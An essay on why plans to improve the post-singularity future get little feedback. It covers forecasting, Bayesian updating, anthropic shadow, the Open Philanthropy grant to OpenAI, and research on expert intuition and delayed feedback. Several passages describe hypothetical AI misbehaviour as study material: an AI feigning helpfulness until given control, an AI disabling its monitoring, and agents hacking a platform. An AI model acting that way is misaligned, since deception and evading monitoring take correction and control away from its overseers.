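# The feedback problem in altruistic plans for the post-singularity future

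## What is a post-singularity goal, and what would feedback on it be?

Some people and organisations devote money and careers to results that will show only after artificial intelligence (AI) has far surpassed human ability. They want to lower the chance that humanity dies out during that change, or to make the world that follows it better. A charity that treats a disease can count its patients' recoveries and change course if too few recover. The feedback problem is that people with post-singularity goals can seldom do this, because the evidence that would settle whether they were right will come only after the change they are preparing for. This matters both to the donors who fund such plans and to the people who make them.

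### The singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of a break in history driven by machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

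The argument works only if each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going, and sceptics doubt this. The economics blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from Noahpinion, summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so that each step takes more effort than the last.

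The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added the claim about prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" exercises in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds well beyond the human level would have a similar advantage over people, who would be roughly as unable to foresee the future as an animal is to foresee a city. He reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

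Vinge did not take the claim so literally as to rule out all planning beyond that point. Later in the same essay he discusses human extinction and the place people might have among superior minds, and he compares humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche. People can choose the initial conditions, though "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". On this milder reading, people cannot foresee the details of the later world, but some of its broad features still depend on what they do beforehand, as any altruistic plan for that world requires.

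The singularity ("the transition" for short) is a transition in which AI far surpasses human ability and changes the world faster than people can foresee. It could happen through Good's intelligence explosion, but a slower process would also qualify if it still changed the world faster than people could foresee.

In late 2026, forecasts of when the singularity would arrive differed by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey from that spring, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that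 AI outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The midpoint estimate for when this would happen, if it did, was 2050.

### Three kinds of post-singularity goal

A post-singularity goal is one whose success or failure depends on how the world is after the transition, regardless of when the work happens. A campaign to pass a law on AI audits by 2028 has a goal that anyone can check that year. But if the campaigners want the law because they think it will help humanity survive the transition, survival is their post-singularity goal and the law is a means to it.

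The easiest such goal to state is preventing human extinction. Extinction is one kind of existential risk, a term that also covers futures in which humanity survives but suffers a permanent, drastic loss of its prospects. Vinge thought that some of these futures might be worse than extinction, and he drew his examples from how people treat animals.

Another goal is to influence who or what holds power after the transition. This could mean keeping AI systems from taking control, or keeping a small group of people from using AI to overthrow a government. Public debate often conflates loss of control with extinction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use "loss of control" to mean that everyone dies, while others use it to mean a gradual slide into irrelevance. A plan to prevent the slide might not prevent the deaths.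 Power can also change hands without a revolt. In *AI #197*, Zvi opposes giving the future over to AI systems even if they share human aims, but grants that the pressure to do so would be very strong once such systems existed, and that the known alternatives all look worse in some way. People who agree on every fact about the transition could still disagree about whether such a handover was a success.

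Other people try to improve the values that will shape the world, whoever ends up in charge. They might argue for wider moral concern for animals or digital minds, hoping this concern lasts until someone can act on it at enormous scale. I. J. Good proposed an early version of this approach, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge called the idea wonderful but said that most of his friends did not believe it, since it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

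Humanity could achieve some of these goals and fail at others. It could survive and keep control but use its new powers cruelly, or lose control to systems that go on to run things rather well. So anyone judging whether a plan worked has to say which goal it was for. For work on values, there may be no agreed way to tell whether it worked, even afterwards.

### What feedback is

Feedback is information about the results of an action that reaches the agent in time to change later actions. How much an agent can learn from it depends on four properties:

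- **Timeliness.** It arrives before the agent has made the choices that it could have improved.
- **Relevance.** It concerns the thing the agent cares about, and not just something nearby that is easier to count.
- **Traceability.** The agent can connect it to the action. This takes some grasp of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action.
- **Frequency.** It comes often enough to separate skill from luck.

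Strength on one property does little to make up for weakness on another. A think tank that counts its newspaper mentions every morning gets prompt and frequent feedback, but it may not know whether it has changed any laws.

Three efforts show how far the properties can vary: a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria; a programme to develop a new vaccine and bring it into use, which can easily take ten years; and a ten-year programme to lower the risk from AI. The third is invented, but it combines kinds of work that real funders support.

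Suppose a foundation commits $100 million to this programme, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036. Half the money pays for research on tests that would reveal whether an AI system is prepared to act against its developers' wishes. The rest pays for training new researchers and advising governments. The founders reason that trained people will devise better tests, and that developers and regulators will adopt these tests and catch dangerous systems before anyone depends on them. The goal is to lower existential risk. The founders guess that the transition has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe without their programme and a 9% chance with it.

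| | Bed-net charity | Vaccine programme | Ten-year AI-risk programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Good: surveys within months of a distribution | Fair: the main trial comes late, but before mass use | Poor: the outcome comes with the transition or after it |
| Relevance | Fair: staff see nets in use and seldom see deaths averted | Good: researchers count cases of the disease | Poor: staff see papers, graduates and adopted tests |
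| Traceability | Good, thanks to randomised trials by others | Good: a comparison group goes without the vaccine | Poor: there is no second world without the programme |
| Frequency | Good: many districts, repeated rounds | Fair: thousands of volunteers, but only one vaccine | Poor: one outcome |

The bed-net charity's feedback is imperfect. Its staff can visit a village and confirm that the nets are hanging over the beds, but they cannot identify a child who would otherwise have died. To trace a fall in deaths to the nets, they rely on trials in which researchers gave nets to some villages before others and compared deaths between the two groups. The charity can apply those results to its own work because malaria in one district is much like malaria in another.

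A long horizon does not by itself rule out feedback. Developers in the vaccine programme may work for years before they learn whether the product protects anyone, but they still learn it before the most important decision, which is whether to give it to millions of people. The trial provides less evidence about the developers' skill than about the vaccine. Results from thousands of volunteers can show beyond reasonable doubt that this vaccine works, without showing whether the team is good at choosing candidates or was lucky with one.

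Even the timeliness of the AI programme depends on whose forecast is right. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will overtake human AI researchers in the programme's first year, before most of its trainees have finished a course. If the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is right, the decisive events will come about fourteen years after the last grant. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than the fast forecasts allow, and also if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

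The outcome would also give the founders little evidence about whether the programme's hundred million dollars had been well spent. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the programme cut the risk from 10% to 9%, as its founders hoped, and that it achieved nothing. Then the transition goes well. That result had a 91% chance if the programme worked and a 90% chance if it was useless, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) the observer's confidence in the programme should rise from 50% to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.90), or about 50.3%. A catastrophe would lower it to about 47%, if the observer survived.

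### Calibrated beliefs and better plans

Feedback can make an agent's beliefs more accurate, and it can make the agent's actions more effective. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

The usual measure for beliefs of this kind is calibration, the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. If a forecaster assigns 80% to each of twenty unrelated statements and sixteen come true, confidence and results agree. If only twelve come true, the success rate is 60% and the forecaster looks overconfident. This could still be bad luck, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly only about 3% of the time. If the forecaster made only five such statements and three came true, the success rate would again be 60%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about 26% of the time. The founders' 9% is a single statement, so its outcome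 would be almost no evidence of how well calibrated they are.

Beliefs about when the transition will come can be partly checked. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated it most, and that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

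Lifland and colleagues had a sharper surprise in November 2026, when they read a new outside assessment of the AI company Anthropic as implying that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by that month at less than 4%. One such miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, and the outside assessors had relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version. Still, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates and began to look for the fault in the model, which is how forecasters are supposed to improve their calibration.

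The foundation in the example would be wise to follow such corrections, since a five-year doctoral scholarship is a poor use of money if the transition looks likely to come in 2028. But a perfect forecast of the date would not tell the foundation whether its tests lower the risk, or whether they lower it more than its advice to governments does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post about AI systems that forecast, explains the difference. An ordinary forecasting question asks whether something will happen, and a conditional question asks how likely it is if something else happens first. A planner wants to answer a causal question, which asks what difference an action would make, and a correct conditional forecast can still mislead about that. For example, catastrophe may well be less likely in worlds where developers adopt the foundation's tests simply because the developers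 who adopt them are careful ones who would have been careful anyway.

Skill at one type of question also may not carry over to another. The post reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

People can also improve a plan without calibrating any belief. Natural selection does this with no beliefs at all, and Vinge remarks that the world then acts as its own simulator. The bed-net charity could deliver nets door to door in some districts and through clinics in others, see where more families sleep under them, and drop the worse method, without anyone needing to write down a probability. The AI programme can improve its training courses this way, since it will know within a year or two which ones produce people who can do the research, but it has no way to do the same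 with the chance of catastrophe.

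## Why does so little feedback reach such plans?

Six obstacles keep the people running the ten-year AI-risk programme from learning whether it lowered the chance of catastrophe. The outcome comes late and only once. Nobody can see what would have happened without the programme. The programme's effect is small compared with the risk it tries to reduce. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to record the outcome. And the transition may change the world so much that earlier lessons no longer hold. Money, time or better measurement can ease some of these obstacles, but several would remain however much of all three a funder had.

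### Late results from a changed world

Anyone who waits long enough will see how the transition went, but too late for the answer to count as feedback. Money cannot bring the result forward. Better measurement can only give people something else to check in the meantime, such as an earlier step, and how well such steps predict the outcome is a separate question. A fast transition would not help much either. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, the foundation may get its answer early, but it will have few later grants to improve.

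The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, faced this difficulty when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a young non-profit AI laboratory. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the funder found it very hard to predict or plan ten or more years ahead. It therefore wanted to work closely with a leading laboratory, which it thought would help it react to events better than supporting any one line of research would. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years. Those reviews could provide feedback on nearer questions, such as whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. But more than nine years later, the transition that the grant was meant to make safer has not happened.

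Even prompt feedback can mislead if people apply it to a world that works differently from the one it came from. OpenAI's history includes a mild example. In 2017 Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's executive director, planned to visit the laboratory about once a week and encourage alignment research, work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, a court report from May 2026, describes a company that had raised well over $100 billion since late 2022 and might soon go public at a valuation of a trillion dollars. Whatever the funder learned about influencing the young non-profit is probably a poor guide to influencing that company. Ordinary commercial growth caused this change, and the transition would cause a far larger one.

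AI systems add a further difficulty. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2025, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for an AI bent on taking over might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. A well-meaning AI would behave the same way, so even a long, spotless record would not distinguish the two. This is one reason some people say that alignment must succeed on the first critical try.

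Money and better measurement can reduce the problem to the extent that researchers can recreate the later conditions in advance. But researchers cannot be sure they have recreated the conditions that matter until the transition is under way.

### One transition and nothing to compare it with

Humanity will go through the transition only once, and nobody will see how it would have gone without the foundation's programme. These are separate problems. If a hundred planets went through the transition with the same programme in place, an observer could estimate the risk of catastrophe fairly well by counting the catastrophes, but would still not know how much the programme had affected that risk.

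A single case can show whether an action worked if people already know what would have happened without it. A mechanic who mends a flat tyre does not need a comparison group, because everyone knows that flat tyres do not mend themselves. Nobody has similar knowledge about what happens to a civilisation that builds machines far more capable than its members.

No amount of money, time or measurement can provide a second transition, but better measurement can partly make up for the missing counterfactual, because a detailed record may show how an outcome came about. Suppose a developer's logs showed that one of the foundation's tests had caught an AI system preparing to disable its monitoring, days before the developer would have given it control of important infrastructure. Those logs would give an observer much better grounds for crediting the programme than humanity's survival alone would.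 The foundation could fund such records. But the observer would still have to judge whether another team would have caught the system a week later, and whether the system could have done any lasting harm.

### Small effects on a large risk

The programme's founders hoped to cut the risk by a full percentage point, but many projects could hope for much less. Suppose another programme cuts the risk of existential catastrophe from 17% to 16.9% if it works, and an observer again starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it worked and a 50% chance that it did nothing. By Bayes' rule, survival should raise the observer's belief that it worked from 50% to 0.831 / (0.831 + 0.830), or about 50.03%.

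A researcher who had spare worlds to experiment on could run a trial, with the programme in half of them. By a common standard, the trial should have no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the programme does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Statisticians call this 80% power at the 5% level. If p₁ is the risk without the programme and p₂ the risk with it, the number of worlds needed in each arm is roughly

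n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a cut from 17% to 16.9%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2815 / 0.001², or about 2.2 million worlds in each arm.

A programme that halved the risk would be among the most important things anyone had ever done, but survival would raise the observer's belief in it only to about 52.4%, and a trial would need about 240 worlds in each arm. The same formulas apply to the founders' hoped-for cut from 10% to 9%.

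| Risk without and with the programme | Belief that it worked, after survival | Belief that it worked, after catastrophe | Worlds needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% and 16.9% | 50.03% | 49.9% | 2.2 million |
| 10% and 9% | 50.3% | 47.4% | 13,500 |
| 17% and 8.5% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 240 |

So people would learn little about the programme even from the final outcome. An observer who was 50% confident that the programme halved the risk would have to see about thirty worlds with the programme come through safely in a row to become 95% confident.

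These figures are also generous, because they assume that the observer knows what the risk would have been without the programme. In practice, people's estimates of that risk differ by far more than any programme could hope to change it. If an observer considers background risks of 5% and 50% equally likely, survival raises their belief in the lower figure from 50% to about 66%. Survivors would therefore learn more about whether the danger had been serious than about whether anyone had reduced it, and many would probably conclude that the programme had been unnecessary.

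More money can help with this obstacle if a larger programme has a larger effect, since doubling the effect cuts the number of worlds needed to detect it to roughly a quarter. But more time would not make a small effect easier to see in a single outcome. Neither would measuring that outcome more precisely, since it would already be clear whether humanity had survived.

An effect can also be far too small to detect and still be worth paying for. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today.

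### Nobody records an extinction

A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than survival about whether the programme had halved the risk, since it would lower the belief that the programme worked from 50% to 33%. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny, would leave people alive who could in principle investigate what had gone wrong, if the regime allowed it.

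Some researchers go further and argue that survival makes people underestimate the danger. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made this argument about natural disasters, using a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives if it does. There are people to look back on the period if no catastrophe happened, which has probability 1 − P, or if one happened and humanity came through it, which has probability PQ. The chance that these people find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

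PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. The true chance of a catastrophe is one in two, which is 5.5 times as large. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) presented an earlier form of the model.

The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history of the probability of an event that would certainly wipe out humanity. Their "anthropic shadow" is the range of catastrophes so severe and recent that, if they had happened, no observers would exist to find them in their past. It could hide the true frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares.

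Better measurement can help where a hazard leaves traces away from Earth. The Moon keeps its craters much longer than Earth does, and an impact there does not eliminate the people who would later count the craters. As of 2010, though, scientists could not date enough lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones came from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. Ćirković and colleagues noted that direct searches for nearby asteroids had become more important than craters for estimating impact risk.

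The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that risk estimates do not need correcting for the shadow. In his view, people should believe what their evidence supports, whether or not they could have had different evidence. A long history without a fatal disaster is evidence that fatal disasters are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row is evidence that a coin seldom lands heads.

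The case for the shadow relies on an analogy with fishing. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch no smaller fish, and so learns nothing about how many of them are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has such large holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, people's existence so late in Earth's history is evidence that fatal disasters are rare, because people are more likely to exist if such disasters are rare.

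The factor of 5.5 comes from leaving this evidence out. Suppose people look back on 22 periods and find two eruptions that their ancestors survived, each of which had a 90% chance of killing everyone. The chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven. If it is one in two, survivors should expect to find about two eruptions, as these people did. If they take their survival for granted, the count therefore favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1. But at that rate humanity would almost certainly have died out, so the fact of survival favours the lower rate by nearly 80,000 to 1. Together, the two favour one in eleven by about 5,000 to 1, the same odds as if they had seen two heads in 22 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was either one in two or one in eleven.

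Thomas gives a similar answer to a worry raised by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who in 2019 estimated the yearly risk that a natural disaster would end the human species. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. They were about a million times more likely to survive that long if the yearly extinction risk was one in a hundred million than if it was seven in a hundred thousand. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that this survival might tell us nothing about the risk if a species needs that long to develop observers who can study its past, since all such observers would find a long history behind them. Thomas replies that lasting long enough to develop observers is itself evidence of low risk, and that counting this evidence restores the original estimate.

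Thomas's argument rests on the premise that in normal situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, which he expects to be controversial. The number of people who ever live depends on whether an early disaster kills everyone, and on some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, that number affects how likely one should think the disaster was. Even so, his side looks stronger, because the 5.5 calculation leaves out how unlikely long survival would be at the higher rate.

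The dispute over whether survival carries information makes little difference to the AI programme. If survival carries none, the observer's belief stays at 50%. Thomas's reasoning would raise it to 50.03%, or to 52.4% if the programme might have halved the risk. A long natural history can provide strong evidence because it contains many periods with roughly the same hazards, but humanity has no such history of AI transitions. If the transition ends in extinction, more money, time or measurement will not let humanity learn from it.

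### Disputes over whether a plan helped or harmed

The calculations so far compare a programme that helped with one that did nothing, but a programme could also do harm. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a programme cut the risk from 17% to 16.9% or raised it to 17.1%. Survival would raise the observer's belief that the programme helped from 50% to only about 50.06%. People could therefore live through the transition without learning whether their programme had raised or lowered the risk.

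The OpenAI grant shows how such a dispute can persist among people who agree on most of the public facts. The $30 million, paid over three years, came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who was to oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the money to be useful in itself, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership. It also argued that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence on events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk, which looks like a good forecast.

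Defenders of the grant can add that OpenAI already had other backers. Without the grant, it might have raised the same money from investors with less interest in safety, or turned to commercial funding sooner. If so, the funder gained a voice inside a leading laboratory at a critical time and did little or nothing to speed up its work.

Critics objected within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, it must be getting something else from the deal. He thought this was validation, since a funder known for its concern about AI risk was now publicly supporting OpenAI as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

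Later events gave the critics more to cite. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. In 2026 the lawsuit that The Straits Times reported on went to trial. Elon Musk, a co-founder, claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable goals, and OpenAI replied that he wanted control of the company and was bitter about its success. A critic could conclude that the funder had used its money and reputation to support a company that accelerated a dangerous technology, and received in return a board seat that carried little power when it mattered.

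To settle the dispute, we would have to know what OpenAI would have done without the grant, and whether a slower OpenAI would have made the transition safer or just let another company take the lead. Better measurement could narrow the disagreement, since the board's private records might show what Karnofsky's presence changed. But the records could not show whether those changes, or any acceleration, were good for humanity in the end. The funder's planned three-year review had the same weakness, since one of its main questions was whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks from advanced AI".

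Another problem is that some of the people who know most about the grant have a personal interest in how others judge it. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who advised the funder. Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours notes that his wife is its co-founder and president, which gives him a large financial stake in its success.

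The funder's current leaders believe that events have supported their early work on AI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying that the early bets "have aged really well". Smith points to Redwood Research, a safety group the funder helped start. OpenAI brought it in to help analyse a July 2026 attack in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

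The funder did see earlier than most that AI would become important and that the world would need such expertise. That supports its forecast about the field, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular grant lowered the risk, since a funder can be right that a danger is important and still make it worse.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether people with well-defined AI projects could now be 60% confident that their work was beneficial, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought people had somewhat more clarity than ten years earlier. But he said that anyone confident of improving the next several billion years was wrong, and he put his own odds barely above even.

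Karnofsky used alignment research as an example of work that could do harm, even though it "seems really nice". A promising method might draw researchers away from one that would have worked. A partial success might make developers think the problem was solved and move ahead too quickly. Methods for controlling AI might also help a small group seize power. Karnofsky even considered that AI systems might have run the world better than humans, and that alignment research would prevent this.

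Wiblin was more hopeful about a shorter horizon. He thought that if work on alignment, security and understanding the inner workings of AI systems had any effect, it would have about a 60% chance of looking beneficial in twenty to fifty years, though most such work would probably make no difference. Karnofsky partly agreed, since confidence is more reasonable when the hoped-for effect is smaller in scope. He added that even bed nets would have close to even odds of doing good if judged by their effects on all future generations. This problem, which philosophers call cluelessness, is not limited to AI.

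Wiblin also found it hard to believe that doubling the size of every kind of safety project would be only 51% likely to benefit the world. Karnofsky accepted this, because random errors tend to cancel out over a larger number of projects. Suppose that all projects have equally large effects, and that each independently has a 51% chance of helping and otherwise does harm. With 100 projects, there is about a 54% chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones. With 10,000, the chance is about 98%. More money could therefore make a good overall result more likely, while leaving the people on each project almost as unsure as before whether their own project helped.

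But the calculation depends on the projects being independent. Many rest on the same assumptions and will fail together if one of those assumptions is wrong. One such assumption concerns how many organisations should control advanced AI. Wiblin noted that having few may make it easier to prevent AI systems from taking over, while having many may make it harder for one group of people to take over. Karnofsky replied that almost any policy work pushes towards one arrangement or the other, and so has a chance approaching 50% of doing harm.

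Open Philanthropy had already faced this question when it made the OpenAI grant. OpenAI initially stressed that AI should be distributed widely, and Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that this might reduce the risk or increase it. Eight years later, after enormous progress in AI, Wiblin said he still did not know the answer.

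## What do people and organisations learn when feedback is late or missing?

People who spend ten years on a post-singularity goal gain plenty of experience, even if they never learn whether they reached it. The directors of the AI-risk programme would read thousands of applications, argue with hundreds of colleagues and form firm views about what works. Psychological research on when such views deserve trust, and management research on how people learn from delayed results, give the directors reason to worry that their confidence would grow much faster than their skill.

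### When experience builds skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they reported that they agreed on most of what mattered.

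Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert learned from earlier cases. This can only work if the environment has high validity, meaning that identifiable cues have a stable relationship to later events or to the results of possible actions. People must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

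Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. The infection gives early signs, and a nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite research in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the task is impossible.

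People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens wicked, and contrasted them with kind ones. In a kind domain people get accurate and reliable feedback, as weather forecasters do, while in a wicked one the feedback is absent or biased, according to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on the education blog Learning Spy. In a later abstract, quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Hogarth described an environment as kind if the setting where people acquire information closely matches the setting where they use it.

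The example from Hogarth that Kahneman and Klein find most compelling is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. But he did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients he suspected, and his predictions came true. The feedback misled him even though it was frequent and concerned exactly what he cared about.

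Parts of the ten-year programme would be kind learning environments. A teacher who sets research exercises, for example, learns within weeks which explanations the students followed. But judging whether the foundation's tests lower existential risk meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Nobody knows which cues, if any, reliably distinguish measures that prevent an AI catastrophe from those that do not, and the staff get no results from which to learn them. The environment is also wicked in Hogarth's later sense, because the staff learn from the world before the transition but need their judgement to be sound during it. They might even repeat the physician's mistake. If the foundation trains most of the researchers in a small field and then asks them whether its approach is sound, their answers will reflect what it taught them.

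Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, which they think is normal. A financial analyst may be good at judging a firm's commercial prospects but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Such people get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, which makes them confident, while the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Similarly, a programme director who is good at choosing students could come to feel just as sure of their judgements about the risk of catastrophe.

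That feeling of confidence is a poor guide. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each one would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate just as clearly. So even good feedback does not always correct people's judgement. Statistical formulas often beat human judges when cues are weak, because formulas use the cues consistently. But building a formula requires a set of similar past cases with measurable outcomes, and there are no past transitions to build one from.

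### Results that arrive late

In the beer distribution game, a team runs a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week every player orders beer from the next one up the chain, and the beer arrives some weeks later. The team pays for every case left in stock and for every order it cannot fill. Customer demand rises once and then stays level, so a good team needs to adjust only once. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) found that a simple rule explained the players' orders well. They started from the demand they expected and adjusted their orders to bring their stock to the level they wanted, but they gave far too little weight to beer they had ordered and not yet received.

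A simple example shows how the mistake happens. Suppose a shop sells four cases a week, waits four weeks for deliveries, and loses ten cases of its reserve to a sudden rush. The owner needs to order ten extra cases only once. But an owner who looks only at the shelf will see that it is still ten cases short in the second, third and fourth weeks, and will order ten extra each time. When the first delivery fills the gap, thirty unwanted cases will be on the way. The supplier sees orders jump from four cases a week to fourteen and then collapse, and may well overreact too.

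These errors are expensive. According to MIT News, the average team in the game has costs of about $2,000, while the lowest possible cost is $200. In the session it described, the two best teams finished below $800 and the two worst above $2,500. *The Beer Game* (2013), a player's account in MIT Technology Review, describes a team that seemed to be doing very well after twenty rounds. Its distributor then had 178 surplus cases, which took seven weeks to clear and added $623 to the team's costs.

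Uncertainty about demand does not explain all of this. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how demand would vary and removed the usual operational reasons for large swings in orders, but the swings persisted. However, Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they played the game repeatedly.

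The foundation could easily make the shop owner's mistake when funding researchers. If it sees a shortage of safety researchers and funds a new group of students for five-year doctorates every year until the shortage eases, it will have paid for four more groups before the first one graduates.

People can also learn to prefer the wrong activity when feedback is delayed. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) models an organisation that divides its resources between activities and learns from the results. It tests four learning methods that differ in complexity and rationality. All four reliably found the best division when delays were short or when the organisation correctly judged how long they were. When the organisation misjudged a long delay, learning slowed significantly, and in many cases it never found the best division. It either wandered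 among the options or settled on a poor one.

A hypothetical workshop makes 100 units a month when everyone works on production. In January its manager moves a quarter of the staff's time to maintenance, and output falls to 75. Everyone then returns to production, and output is 100 in both February and March. In April the maintenance takes effect and output reaches 150. The maintenance therefore loses 25 units in January and gains 50 in April. But a manager who expects results within the month will compare January's 75 units with the average of about 117 over the three months of full production, and conclude that maintenance is a waste of time. A larger gain in April would raise that average and make maintenance look even worse.

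A manager who knows about the three-month lag can avoid this error. The foundation also knows about its lag, which should at least stop it from judging its grants by an uneventful 2030. But it can't wait for its results the way the manager can wait for the April figures, because its programme may end before they arrive.

### Near misses

People can also misread feedback that arrives promptly. If a spacecraft returns safely only because a damaged part happened to hold, the project's managers could count the flight as a success, or as a warning that the same decisions could easily have destroyed the spacecraft.

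A near miss can be strong evidence of a flaw. Suppose a spacecraft design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound design has a near miss on 2% of flights and fails on 0.5%, while a flawed one has a near miss on 20% and fails on 5%. By Bayes' rule, one near miss should raise an engineer's belief that the design is flawed from 50% to 91%. An engineer who records only that the flight did not fail would lower that belief to 49%.

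Near misses may be the most useful feedback that people working on existential risk can get before a catastrophe. If an AI system tried to disable its monitoring and failed only because a server happened to crash, its developer would have learned something important about the danger. But the developer might also count the episode as a sign that its safeguards work.

### From an afternoon to a decade

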